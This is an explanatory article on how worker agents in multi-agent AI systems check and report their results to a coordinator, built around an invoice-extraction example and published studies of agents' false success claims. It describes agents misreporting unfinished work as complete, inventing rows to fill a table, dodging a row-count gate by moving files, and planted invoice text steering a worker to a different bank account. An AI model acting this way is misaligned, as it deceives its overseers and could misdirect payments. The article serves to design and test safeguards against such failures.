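# Self-checks by a worker agent before it hands results to a trusted coordinator

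## How a worker agent hands a result to a coordinator

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking its own steps. It opens files, runs searches or code, looks at the results and decides what to do next. When a task is too long or too varied for one agent, developers divide it among several. One agent, the coordinator, splits the task into parts and gives each part to another agent, a worker, which does it and returns a result. Technical papers and product manuals also call the coordinator an "orchestrator" or "lead agent" and the worker a "subagent". *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this arrangement in the AI company Anthropic's research product. A lead agent analyses the user's question, starts several workers that search different aspects of it at the same time, and compiles an answer from what they return.

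The coordinator usually does not see how a worker did its job. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, only a worker's final message goes back to the agent that started it, not the files it read or the dead ends it tried. This keeps the coordinator's context (the text its model has in view) short, which is much of the reason for dividing the work, but it also means that the coordinator builds on work it did not observe. One common precaution is a self-check, which the worker runs on its own output before it may report success. The close gate is the point that work must get past before anyone marks it as done.

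Suppose a worker receives a folder of 40 invoices and must write one table row for each, with the supplier, date, amount and bank account. Three of the files are damaged and will not open, so the best honest result is 37 rows and the names of the three damaged files. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a security design for systems of this kind, uses a similar test task with 12 PDF invoices and a broken document reader.

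### One handoff in order

The coordinator first writes the assignment. Anthropic recommends including an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, after finding that workers given instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage" misread the task or repeated each other's searches. For the invoices, the coordinator would name the folder, the columns and the reading tool. It should also say what to do with a file that does not open, because "one row for each", taken literally, means 40 rows.

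A worker has little information beyond its assignment. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write machine-checkable proofs. The coordinator sets each worker's role, instructions, background notes, files and model, and the worker cannot see the coordinator's conversation. This limits the worker's self-check as well as its work. If the user told the coordinator to expect 40 invoices and the coordinator did not pass the number on, the worker can only check its row count against the invoices in the folder.

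The worker then opens the files and copies the figures into a table. When it has finished, or got as far as it can, it runs the self-check. It might check that the number of rows matches the number of files, reopen some invoices and compare them with the table, or look for amounts that make no sense. It uses the same tools, and normally the same context, that it used to produce the table.

The worker returns its result with a report. In *RobotUse* (2026), a worker returns either when it has reached its subgoal or when it cannot go on without a change to the subgoal or its constraints, and it reports the outcome, the reason and any unresolved issues. The second case matters for the invoices because a worker that may return an unfinished job has less reason to present it as finished. Mallick and colleagues use a stricter form, in which the worker reports either success, with the output, or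 failure, with reasons from a fixed list (a missing input, a tool it was not given, a result it could not corroborate) and a progress report on what it established, from which sources, and where it stopped. A result with 37 good rows out of 40 doesn't fit either label well. For a fuller report, the worker can return an evidence packet with the result, which is a structured record of what it checked, how it checked it and what it left unchecked.

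The software running a worker can also add information to its report. When a worker reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks the returned output as partial, even if the worker doesn't report that it is incomplete.

The coordinator can now accept the table, send it back, give the three files to a worker with a better reader, or pass the table on with the gap stated. Systems differ a good deal in what they base this decision on. Mallick and colleagues' basic coordinator treats a part as complete when neither the worker nor the surrounding software has reported a failure, and does not assess the output. The coordinator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) marks a result as resolved only when the evidence suffices, and otherwise as unresolved, even if the workers have stopped or a verifier has run. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise asks for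 task-specific evidence beyond the worker's message that it has finished.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the protocol and declared itself done, from a verification contract, which would establish that the output is right. Its example of confusing the two is a few lines of code that accept any output containing the words "tests: pass". A coordinator that searches a report for "40 of 40 rows checked" makes the same mistake, because the worker could have written those words without opening a file.

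### Where a check can sit

A check can run inside the worker, between the worker and the coordinator, or inside the coordinator. The main difference is who can tamper with the check.

The worker runs the self-check itself. The coordinator or a developer writes the instructions for the check, but the worker carries them out, so it can shorten the check, misapply it, or report a pass without having run it. Anyone whose text the worker reads may also be able to cause these failures, including, in the example, whoever wrote the invoices.

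Fixed code or a separate model can check a worker's result before it reaches the coordinator. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a script that Claude Code can run when an agent tries to mark a task as completed. If the script reports failure, the task stays open and the error message goes back to the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a grader that compares the output with a written list of criteria in a separate context, where it cannot see the agent's reasoning. The motive given in Anthropic's *Outcomes* is that agents are "good at producing things that look done".

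Whoever controls the settings controls this kind of gate. In Claude Code, the script's entry can be in a settings file in the project folder or in settings that an administrator manages, which other settings cannot switch off. The administrator's settings are much safer, because a worker with permission to edit the project folder might be able to change the file there. The script's inputs also need to be fixed. If a script compares the number of rows with the number of files in the folder, the worker could move the three damaged invoices somewhere else. Both counts would then be 37 and the gate would open, even though nobody had changed the script.

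A worker can also finish without passing its checks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* includes a script that keeps an agent from ending its turn while tests fail. To avoid an endless loop, the script lets the agent stop if it is already continuing because of an earlier refusal, even if the tests still fail. Similarly, the grader in Anthropic's *Define outcomes* can return "satisfied" or "max_iterations_reached", among other verdicts, and the session goes idle after either. A coordinator told only that the work has ended can't tell whether it passed.

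The coordinator might check a result by opening five invoices and comparing them with the table. The worker plays no part in writing the coordinator's instructions, but it writes the message that the coordinator reads, and that message can contain instructions. Claude Code therefore scans a worker's final message for text that imitates system tags or the markers of a new turn. It inserts a character to keep such text from being read as a real tag or marker, but never removes or rewords what the worker wrote. Mallick and colleagues go further. After a failure, the part of their system that revises the plan receives only entries from the fixed list and none of the worker's prose.

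### Mistaken workers and compromised workers

An honest worker can still return a wrong table. It might misread a 7 as a 1, or count a file as read when the file reader returned an empty page. It would correct the error if it noticed it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed the task when the actual state shows otherwise, as when an airline's agent announces a refund that is not recorded in the database. In an honest failure, the agent acknowledges that it could not do the task. If three of the 40 invoices would not open, "all 40 entered" would be a false success, while "37 entered, three would not open" would be a useful honest failure. False success is common, but its frequency varies a great deal by setting. Neither definition mentions motive, so a false success can come from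 an honest worker or a compromised one.

A compromised worker serves an aim other than its assignment, and it can come to do so in several ways:

- Text steers it. One invoice contains a line addressed to AI readers that gives a different bank account for the supplier, and the worker enters that account (security researchers call this prompt injection).
- It is malicious. Someone has built or taken over the worker to divert payments, and it changes account numbers throughout the table and reports a clean check.
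- Its training rewarded the wrong thing. Full tables scored better in training than honest gaps, so the worker invents three plausible rows for the damaged files and reports 40 of 40.

The coordinator may not be able to distinguish these cases from each other, or from an honest mistake, by looking at the table, but they call for different responses. The steered worker may have handled the other 39 files faithfully, and a new session that never reads the planted line won't be affected by it. A malicious worker needs replacing. If training is the cause, there is no attacker to shut out, and another session of the same model will have the same habit.

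An honest worker uses the self-check to look for mistakes, and a good check gives it a second chance to catch one, such as a misread 7. A compromised worker may control both the check and what it reports about the check, so a reported pass is weak evidence on its own.

### Two error rates

Any check can go wrong in two directions. It makes a false accept when it passes work that is wrong, and a false reject when it refuses work that is right. To compare checks, one needs these as rates:

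- The false accept rate is the number of wrong items that pass, divided by the number of all wrong items.
- The false reject rate is the number of right items that the check refuses, divided by the number of all right items.

Suppose the worker has returned 40 rows after all. It invented three, for the damaged files, and misread a figure in five more, which leaves 32 right rows and eight wrong ones. A check then goes through the table row by row, with these invented counts:

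| | Check passes the row | Check refuses the row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row is right | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Row is wrong | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The false accept rate is 2/8, or 25%. The false reject rate is 4/32, or 12.5%.

Of the 30 rows that passed, two are wrong, or about 7%. This error share is easy to confuse with the two earlier figures, but it differs from both because it depends on the worker as well as the check. If a worse worker produced 24 wrong rows and 16 right ones, the same check, at the same two rates, would pass six wrong rows and 14 right ones, so 30% of the rows that passed would be wrong.

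Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The check in the table is right on 34 of 40 rows (85%). A check that passes every row without looking is right on 32 (80%), but its false accept rate is 100%.

Whether false rejects or false accepts matter more depends on the work. A false reject wastes time and may lead the worker to change a correct row, while a false accept puts a wrong amount or bank account into the books. The same definitions apply to whole tables, but each handoff then yields only one verdict, so the counts have to come from many handoffs. At either level, someone has to determine independently of the check which items are wrong.

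### Why the coordinator counts as trustworthy

Evaluating a worker's self-check requires assuming that some other part of the system is reliable, and the natural choice is the coordinator. Mallick and colleagues explicitly trust the coordinator, its planner and the servers that supply tools and models, but not the workers. The coordinator must be trusted because it makes the final decision on whether a task is done. If it served some other aim, it could close the task despite a worker's refusal or ignore an accurate report that three invoices are missing, and no check inside the worker would help.

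Trust here covers the coordinator's aims but not its competence. A trustworthy coordinator can still write a vague assignment, overlook the line in the report that names the damaged files, or be misled by text in a worker's message. The assumption of a trusted coordinator tends to come with others. Mallick and colleagues also assume that tools run faithfully, although a malicious worker may lie about what a tool returned. They leave the correctness of outputs out of scope because open-ended tasks often lack a known right answer. Correctness is easier to check for the invoices, since anyone with the 37 readable files can compare them with the table.

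The assumption that the coordinator can be trusted is weakest when the coordinator and worker are the same model. This is the case in *RobotUse*, where only their contexts differ. The worker has read the invoices and the coordinator has not, which is a fair reason to trust the coordinator more when the danger is planted text. But this difference doesn't help when the danger comes from training. If the model learned to prefer full tables to honest gaps, it will have that preference in both roles, and as coordinator it may be too ready to accept a table with all 40 rows filled in.

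## Writing the self-check step by step

For the 40 invoices, the coordinator could put these instructions for the self-check in the assignment:

1. Before opening any invoice, save a list of the files in the folder and write down the criteria that the table must meet.
2. After saving the table, open the saved file again.
3. Run the scripts that check the file names, the columns and the formats.
4. Compare the bank account in every row with the invoice, then compare all four fields in ten rows that a script picks at random.
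5. For each criterion, record what you ran and what came out.
6. List every file without a row and every check you did not run.
7. Report success, a partial result or a failure.
8. If a check finds a fault, repair it and run all the checks again, at most twice. Then report whatever is still wrong.

### Criteria before work

A usable criterion can turn out to be false and includes a way to test it. "Extract the invoices carefully" gives the worker nothing to test, because no extracted table could clearly fail it.

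| Criterion | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every file has a row or a place on the list of unreadable files | A script compares the table with the saved file list | A row of invented figures |
| Every row has a supplier, date, amount and bank account in the agreed format | A script reads the saved table | A wrong value in the right format |
| The values match the invoices | The worker reopens the invoices and compares | Errors in fields it did not compare, or misreads twice |

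The worker needs the success criteria before it opens an invoice. Once it knows that three files are damaged, it can easily settle on a criterion that its table already meets, such as "every row is complete", which a table of 20 rows could pass as well as one of 37. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by recording the objective and success criteria when it creates a task. The worker later files a structured claim that the task is done, and it may not fill in that claim after answering in prose.

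Ideally the coordinator writes the criteria, because a worker that misreads the task will probably repeat the mistake in its own criteria. If the worker takes "date" to mean the due date, it will fill the column with due dates and then confirm that the column contains due dates. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* treats the handoff as a "data contract". Developers write down the acceptance criteria and the handoff format in advance, and they give the format a version number so that the receiver can reject a report that doesn't fit it.

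### The saved result, and scripts before judgement

By the end of the job, the worker's context contains its own description of what it wrote, which may not match the saved file. A write may have failed halfway, or a spreadsheet program may have treated the account number 00412207 as a quantity and dropped the leading zeros. The worker can only see this by opening the saved table. It also has to reopen the invoices, because a 7 misread as a 1 usually looks plausible in the table. If it can, it should read them a different way the second time, for example from an image of the page instead of the extracted text, because a file reader that returned an empty page once will probably do so again.

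Scripts should run before the model judges anything. A script that counts rows takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. Scripts can also find a missing column, and comparing figures in a table that lacks one is mostly pointless.

Unlike a row count, the model's judgement may be biased towards its earlier choices, because they are still in its context and agreeing with them is the easiest way to continue. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, gives "Did you miss anything?" as an example of a weak request for review. The slides argue that this bias exists but don't measure it.

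A script should also pick the rows for the full comparison at random, since the worker might favour rows it is already sure of. If five of the 37 rows contain a wrong amount, a random sample of ten still misses all five about 19% of the time. If only one row is wrong, the sample misses it 73% of the time. Both figures assume that the worker recognises every error it looks at. Because a sample can miss errors, and a single wrong bank account can send a payment to the wrong place, the instructions above require the worker to compare every bank account.

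### Evidence and omissions

Specific evidence is useful mainly because it lets someone else repeat the test. If the worker writes "40 files on the list, 37 rows, 3 unreadable" instead of "Row count: passed", the coordinator can run the same count and compare the numbers.

Checks on the rows of a table don't find missing rows. The worker should therefore go through the saved file list and mark each file as entered, unreadable or not attempted, then do the same for the checks it was supposed to run. It is less likely to make an accidental mistake this way than by answering a general question about whether anything is missing. Nguyen and Tran require the evidence record to list what is missing as well as what is there.

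The worker should also return the paths of the table and its check results, so that the coordinator can read the originals. According to UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things to disappear when agents pass on summaries of summaries. In the invoice example, the names of the three damaged files are the kind of detail a summary would drop.

### Success, partial result or failure

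The worker should base the status on the criteria, counting any criterion it did not test as unmet, a rule that engineers call failing closed. If the table met every criterion, the worker reports success. If the table fell short but part of it is usable, and the worker can say exactly which part, it reports a partial result. Otherwise it reports a failure.

Under these rules, 37 rows and three named files make a partial result. In UT Austin's slides, a partial result is valid when the status and the open questions state exactly what remains. In the design by Mallick and colleagues, which allows only success or failure, the worker would have to report a failure. The worker would get its progress report back if the coordinator gave it the same part again, but a replacement worker would not, so a replacement with a better file reader might start again from the first invoice. A designer who wants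 to keep the 37 rows therefore needs the partial status.

The coordinator should not upgrade the status either. In Nguyen and Tran's system, it cannot report work as complete if the worker reported it as partial.

### A limit on repairs

After a repair, the worker should run every check again, because a change to one row can damage another. It also needs a limit on the number of repair rounds. If three of 40 files do not open, a worker that must continue until it has 40 rows can finish only by inventing three. Each extra round also adds another chance that a check will wrongly reject a correct row and lead the worker to change it.

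UT Austin's slides put a stopping rule in the assignment, such as "stop after one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes". Their procedure for review by another model allows three rounds before escalation. These limits are conventions, and a designer should adjust them to the task.

AWS separates two kinds of escalation. A task that needs a capability the agent lacks should go to another agent. If confidence is low, the stakes are high or the agent has used up its retries, the task should go to a person. The damaged invoices would first go to a worker with a better reader, while an invoice whose bank account doesn't match the supplier's earlier invoices should go to a person.

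### Making failure as easy to report as success

The format of a report affects what a worker puts in it. If reporting success takes one word and reporting failure takes a page of explanation, the worker can finish fastest by reporting success. If the software accepts only reports of success, the worker can't finish without reporting it.

A gate that keeps the worker running until all tests pass fails to separate whether the worker may stop from whether the task is done. A worker that has filed a complete failure report should be allowed to stop while the task stays open.

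Reporting success should also take about as much effort as reporting failure. In Mallick and colleagues' format, a success report is shorter because only a failure requires reasons and a progress report. They ran 14 tasks five times each without an attacker, and on one of their three models, deepseek-v4-pro, only 29 of the 70 trials succeeded. Most of the other trials ended in a wrong result, and in about a third of those, every worker had reported success, sometimes with an incomplete list of failing tests or a build that still did not work. Nobody knows whether a more demanding success report would have reduced this number, but requiring the same record for every status is a precaution that takes little extra work.

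### A fixed list of failure conditions

A worker can report a failure more easily if it can choose the reason from a list. Mallick and colleagues use 13 conditions, which they based on an earlier classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **Tools:** endpoint transient fault, endpoint access denied, capability not granted.
- **The assignment:** directive underspecified, directive incorrect, constraints unsatisfiable.
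- **Information:** input artifact absent, input lacks required datum, upstream input contradicted, information not found.
- **Checks and limits:** result uncorroborated, budget exhausted.
- **No report at all:** no close-out.

The worker can report the first 12 conditions. The software around it records "no close-out" when the worker crashes, blocks or runs out of time without reporting anything. Each condition comes with an ordered list of suggested repairs, which the coordinator's planner may follow or ignore.

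*Capability not granted* means the worker has no tool that can do what the task requires, including when its tools cannot decode the material. It is the right condition for the three damaged invoices. *Input artifact absent* applies only when the worker has confirmed that a file is missing, not just unreadable. The distinction matters because the suggested repairs differ. For a missing capability, the planner can give the worker another tool, pass the job to another worker, or add a step that converts the files. For a missing file, it would look for a step that produces or retrieves it.

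*Input lacks required datum* covers an invoice that opens normally but shows no bank account number, when the worker has read the file and cannot work out the number from the rest of it. The first suggestion is to add an earlier step that supplies the number, perhaps from a list of suppliers. Without this condition, a worker with an empty cell to fill might copy the number from another invoice.

*Directive underspecified* applies when the instructions allow two readings that would lead to different outputs, and the inputs don't show which one is right. For example, an assignment might ask for the "date" from invoices that show both an invoice date and a due date. The natural fix is to clarify the instruction, which takes much less work before the worker has filled in 37 rows than afterwards.

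*Result uncorroborated* means the worker has a result but did not complete a check that the assignment required, such as a second reading of the source. It is the most useful condition for a self-check because it lets a worker return a table and report that it did not compare the table with the invoices. The coordinator can then add a verification step. The condition applies only if the check was specified in the assignment, which is another reason to write the criteria down first.

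*Budget exhausted* means that the worker reached its deadline or tool-call limit, and that the remaining work is the same kind it has already been doing. A worker that stopped at invoice 25 would choose this option. The planner can let the worker continue or split the remaining work into smaller parts.

The list's drawback is that a code cannot convey details the designer did not foresee. Mallick and colleagues compared the list with a version in which the worker explained its failure in prose and the planner read the explanation. In trials without an attacker, the prose version succeeded more often on two models (74.3% against 64.3% of trials on gpt-5.6-sol, and 51.4% against 41.4% on deepseek-v4-pro) and less often on the third (60.0% against 65.7% on gpt-5.6-terra). The tasks that failed with the fixed list often depended on something a worker had discovered during the task, such as where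 the data was.

They accept this loss of detail because a worker's prose, unlike a code, can contain instructions aimed at the planner. The worker can still pass on some of the detail in a safer form. If the coordinator has its own numbered list of the 40 files, the worker can report "capability not granted: files 8, 19 and 33", and the coordinator can look up the names.

### The evidence packet

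The steps above produce everything an evidence packet needs. UT Austin's version, which the slides call a receipt, has six fields: status, claim, evidence, commands run, open questions and result path. Nguyen and Tran's version adds fields for missing evidence and evidence quality. The packet below combines these fields with a failure condition and a record of repairs. A careless worker and a careful one have each filled it in for the same 37 rows.

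| Field | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Complete | Partial |
| Claim | All invoices processed | 37 rows written; 3 of 40 files unreadable |
| Result | The table | Path of the saved table and a hash of its contents |
| Evidence | Checked carefully | File list: 40 files, 37 rows, 3 unreadable. Formats: 37 of 37 rows correct. Bank accounts: 37 of 37 match. All four fields: 10 of 10 sampled rows match |
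| Commands run | (blank) | Names of the two scripts, the sampled row numbers, and the path of the saved output |
| Not done | None | No rows for invoice-08, invoice-19 and invoice-33. No second reading of supplier, date and amount in 27 rows |
| Failure condition | None | Capability not granted: the file reader cannot decode the three files |
| Open questions | None | Does another worker have a reader that can repair damaged PDFs? |
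| Repairs | (blank) | One round: corrected the date format in row 12, then ran all checks again |

"All invoices processed" might be true if trying to open a file counts as processing it. The coordinator cannot tell from the packet whether the table has 40 rows or 37, and the packet contains nothing specific enough to test. The careful packet includes several numbers that the coordinator can check in seconds, and a plain statement that nobody has read 27 of the amounts a second time.

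The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the table changes after the check, the hash changes too. The coordinator should therefore compute the hash itself to confirm that it received the version the worker checked.

A program can reject a packet with blank fields before the coordinator reads it, which is one reason UT Austin gives for using a structured format. But the program cannot verify that the entries are true, and it would accept "Checked carefully" in the evidence field. The format should therefore ask for numbers and file paths where possible.

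### A system that refuses to close without evidence

In Nguyen and Tran's case study, software enforces records like these. A worker can propose that a task is complete but cannot close it. A separate verifier decides whether to close the task, and it can read the work but not change it. If the verifier could quietly repair a faulty result and approve it, the log would no longer show what the worker had delivered.

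The verifier admits a claim only if 11 conditions hold. The claim must describe finished work, the evidence must be strong enough, the objective and the success criteria must still be current, and no known blocker may remain, among other things. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Success* means that all the conditions hold.
- *Blocked* means that the claim is not acceptable yet but that the task is recoverable. The system then requires a named owner and a next step.
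- *Failed* means that work cannot continue safely within the present scope.
- *Skipped* means that the verifier did not approve the claim and that the system has not yet decided what to do next. Recording this keeps unresolved claims from vanishing from the log.

The evidence that the gate works is thin. Of 1,800 verification events with a recorded outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success. But this figure does not measure how often the work was right, and nearly all the events came from tests, drills and other activity outside production. Only 17 came from production, of which nine ended in success and eight were blocked. Nguyen and Tran did not compare the system with one without the gate, and they do not claim that the gate improved results. They do claim that the records let a person inspect how each decision was made.

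But the log records the same generic reason for all eight blocked production events, so nobody can tell from it whether the evidence was weak, the criteria were out of date or something else was wrong. A fixed list of specific conditions, like the one Mallick and colleagues use, would have kept these causes distinct.

Nguyen and Tran also ran an advisory rule-based checker alongside the verifier. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as blocked or risky, and only two of those warnings were correct. Letting the checker block work would have stopped a great deal that was acceptable, so they kept it advisory.

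### Running the check when a worker tries to stop

A developer can write the self-check into the worker's instructions and hope the worker follows them, or have the software start the check at the right moment. Current frameworks support the second option in different ways.

In Claude Code, a hook is an action that the software runs when an event occurs. It can be a script, a call to a web service, a prompt to a model or another agent. The SubagentStop event occurs when a worker finishes, and its hook receives the worker's final message and the location of its full transcript. If the hook returns a decision to block, the worker keeps running and receives the stated reason as its next instruction. For example, a script could open the saved table, find that row 12 has no bank account and send the worker back with that information.

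From version 2.1.271, a check in the SubagentStop hook can easily inspect the wrong text, because a worker may deliver its report through a tool called SubagentHandback before it stops. The final message the hook receives is then only the worker's closing remark, if it made one. To inspect the report before it reaches the coordinator, the developer needs a hook that runs before the SubagentHandback call.

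A developer can use two hooks to separate permission to stop from permission to close the task. The first, on the worker's report, would require a complete evidence packet with any of the three statuses. The second would run when an agent tries to mark the task as completed, and would require the table to meet the criteria. A worker with 37 rows and an accurate packet would pass the first hook but not the second.

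The limit on repairs also needs its own counter. Claude Code overrides a stop hook that has blocked the main agent from stopping eight times in a row, but the count resets to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that edits the table between blocks might never reach eight.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, provides output guardrails. AI Singapore's *Hands-On with Agents SDK* (2025) explains that these run on an agent's final response and can be either a model or a fixed rule. If a guardrail finds a violation, it raises an exception, which interrupts the program. The developer has to write the code that catches the exception and decides whether the worker gets another try.

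These guardrails may also not check a worker's output at all. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the run's final output. A worker that returns its table to a coordinator is normally not that agent. When one agent manages others, OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the effect, which in the example would be the tool that writes the table or the one that schedules payments. A developer can also make a tool wait for a person's approval.

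An evaluator loop uses a model to decide whether the work meets a stated condition, and sends the agent back to work if it doesn't. Claude Code's /goal command is a simple version: the user states a condition, and a prompted model checks it whenever the agent tries to stop. The grader in Anthropic's Managed Agents is another example.

Mallick and colleagues added a check of this kind to their own system. When a worker reports success, a model compares the output with the assignment and either accepts it or assigns conditions from the same list of failures. On deepseek-v4-pro, the check raised successes in trials without an attacker from 29 to 38 out of 70. It made little difference on the other two models, where workers seldom reported wrong results as successes.

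Finally, the developer has to decide what happens when the check breaks. If a check cannot run, for instance because its settings name a model that does not exist, a separate guardrails library from OpenAI treats it by default as having found no violation. The developer must switch on a strict mode to get an error instead. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action by default if the review times out or is unavailable. A close gate should also block when its check cannot run, because otherwise a typo in the settings could let every table through.

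## How well workers find their own honest mistakes

An honest worker can run every step of its self-check and still report success on wrong work, because it can't fix an error it doesn't recognise. Researchers have mostly measured whether agents' claims of success are true and whether models can grade their own answers, both of which are simpler than a full self-check.

### False success in customer service

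Advani collected 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. It scores each run by comparing the final state of the company's database with the state the task required, so an agent can't improve its score with a confident closing message. Agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 of the runs.

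A program then sorted these failures by the agent's last message. It looked for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and for phrases that admit failure or transfer the customer, such as "I cannot". Messages with both kinds or neither counted as ambiguous. A human reader agreed with the program on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. A coordinator needs to know the share of success claims that are false, which is smaller because the agents completed most tasks. The airline runs included about 177 false successes and 1,404 real ones, so about 11% of success claims were false if the agents claimed success every time they succeeded.

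In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently of the agent, false success made up only 3% of failures. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can contradict them, or the customer's replies may have alerted the agent that a fix had not worked. But this is one domain with 15 false successes, and it also differs from the other two domains in other ways, so Advani treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

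The share of failures that were false successes varied even more across models than across domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no database lookup to see whether it had, so extra reasoning does not replace a check.

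### False success among coding agents

AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music, provides a cleaner measurement. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests on the apps' data determine whether the task succeeded. The models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) all date from 2024 or earlier, so a current worker would probably fail far fewer of these tasks.

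The recorded runs cover four agent designs. Two of them, react and plan_exec, wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so a coordinator can't use their status field to judge whether the work is right. Advani therefore analysed only the other two, full_code_refl and ipfuncall. The name full_code_refl suggests a reflection step, in which the agent reviews its own work, but the study does not describe one.

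In these two designs, agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, so their self-assessment had a false accept rate of 75.8%. The rate was 74.9% for full_code_refl and 77.3% for ipfuncall, so if full_code_refl did include reflection, it made little difference. The comparison is loose because the designs differ in other ways.

In the same counts, the agents reported "fail" 454 times and were right every time, but 71% of their 2,014 "success" reports were false. A coordinator could have believed every report of failure but should have doubted most reports of success. The 71% depends on how bad these agents were at the tasks, but other agents' reports of success are probably also less reliable than their reports of failure.

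False success was most common on the easiest tasks, where it made up 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. In a typical false success, the agent read data several times, changed nothing and then reported that the task was done. A worker can catch this with little effort by listing the actions that were supposed to change something and reading the result of each one.

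### What a transcript gives away

Advani also tested whether outside models could spot false successes by reading a run's transcript. The results matter for self-checks because a worker that only rereads its own work sees much the same material.

The study reports the results as AUROC. The judge gives each run a score for how likely it is to have failed, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Below 0.5, the judge gives the real success the higher failure score more often than not. Unlike the false accept and false reject rates, AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between passing and failing.

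The study tested five models as judges with five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges the benchmark's description of the correct outcome did not help, and Claude scored 0.632 with it. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agents' calls to the apps and had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54.

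The proposed explanation is that judges are swayed by confident closing language. On customer-service runs that had all failed, the judges rated runs where the worker admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs where it claimed success. A coordinator that relied on such a judge would treat workers that admitted failure more harshly than workers that falsely claimed success.

But closing language can't be the whole explanation. Removing the final message raised Claude's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and it lowered the score of another judge, DeepSeek-R1. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and Advani suggests that the judges there took a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success. In both cases the judges seem to have relied on how finished work usually looks, without finding out what had changed in the database.

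The transcripts did contain useful clues. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen customer-service tasks. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. It learned how false successes tend to read in one domain, so it can help reviewers choose which runs to inspect, but it can't verify whether a run succeeded.

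### Asking a model whether its answer is right

The simplest self-check is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with five small open models of roughly one to eight billion parameters. Each model chose an answer, then judged it true or false in response to a second prompt. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence.

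The test also included a signal that needs no second prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could produce, and it chooses among the options by comparing those probabilities. Phalod turned the probabilities directly into a confidence score in two ways, either averaging them over the length of the option or adding them up. A self-check has to beat both scores to justify the extra prompt.

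On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the self-check clearly helped three of the five models. For Qwen-7B, AUROC rose from 0.555 with the averaged score to 0.886 with the self-check, while the summed score reached 0.753. In practice the gap was narrower. If the system kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 12.1% of them were wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with the summed score. If it kept 80%, the summed score did better, with 23.5% wrong against 27.1%. (The two scores sometimes choose different answers, so part of the difference comes from the answers themselves.)

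The self-check did much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's self-check AUROC was 0.667, below the summed score's 0.742. TinyLlama's self-check AUROC was 0.363, so the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the question lowered Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548.

The models were small and the questions short, so a current worker extracting invoices might do better. But the contrast between the two sets of questions makes sense, because when a wrong answer comes from a false belief, asking the model again will usually bring back the same belief.

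### Models grading their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps from 200 of these solutions. A step counted as right only if it was correct, adequately justified and free of any earlier error. The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps.

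These are five of the results, converted into the error rates defined earlier. They cover solutions by all three authors, so the rates for the first three models combine grading their own work with grading other models' work.

| Model marking the steps | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% |
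| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.9% | 1.6% |

The weaker models passed nearly everything, which is why their false reject rates are so low. Many of the mistakes they missed were gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one value, and an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct.

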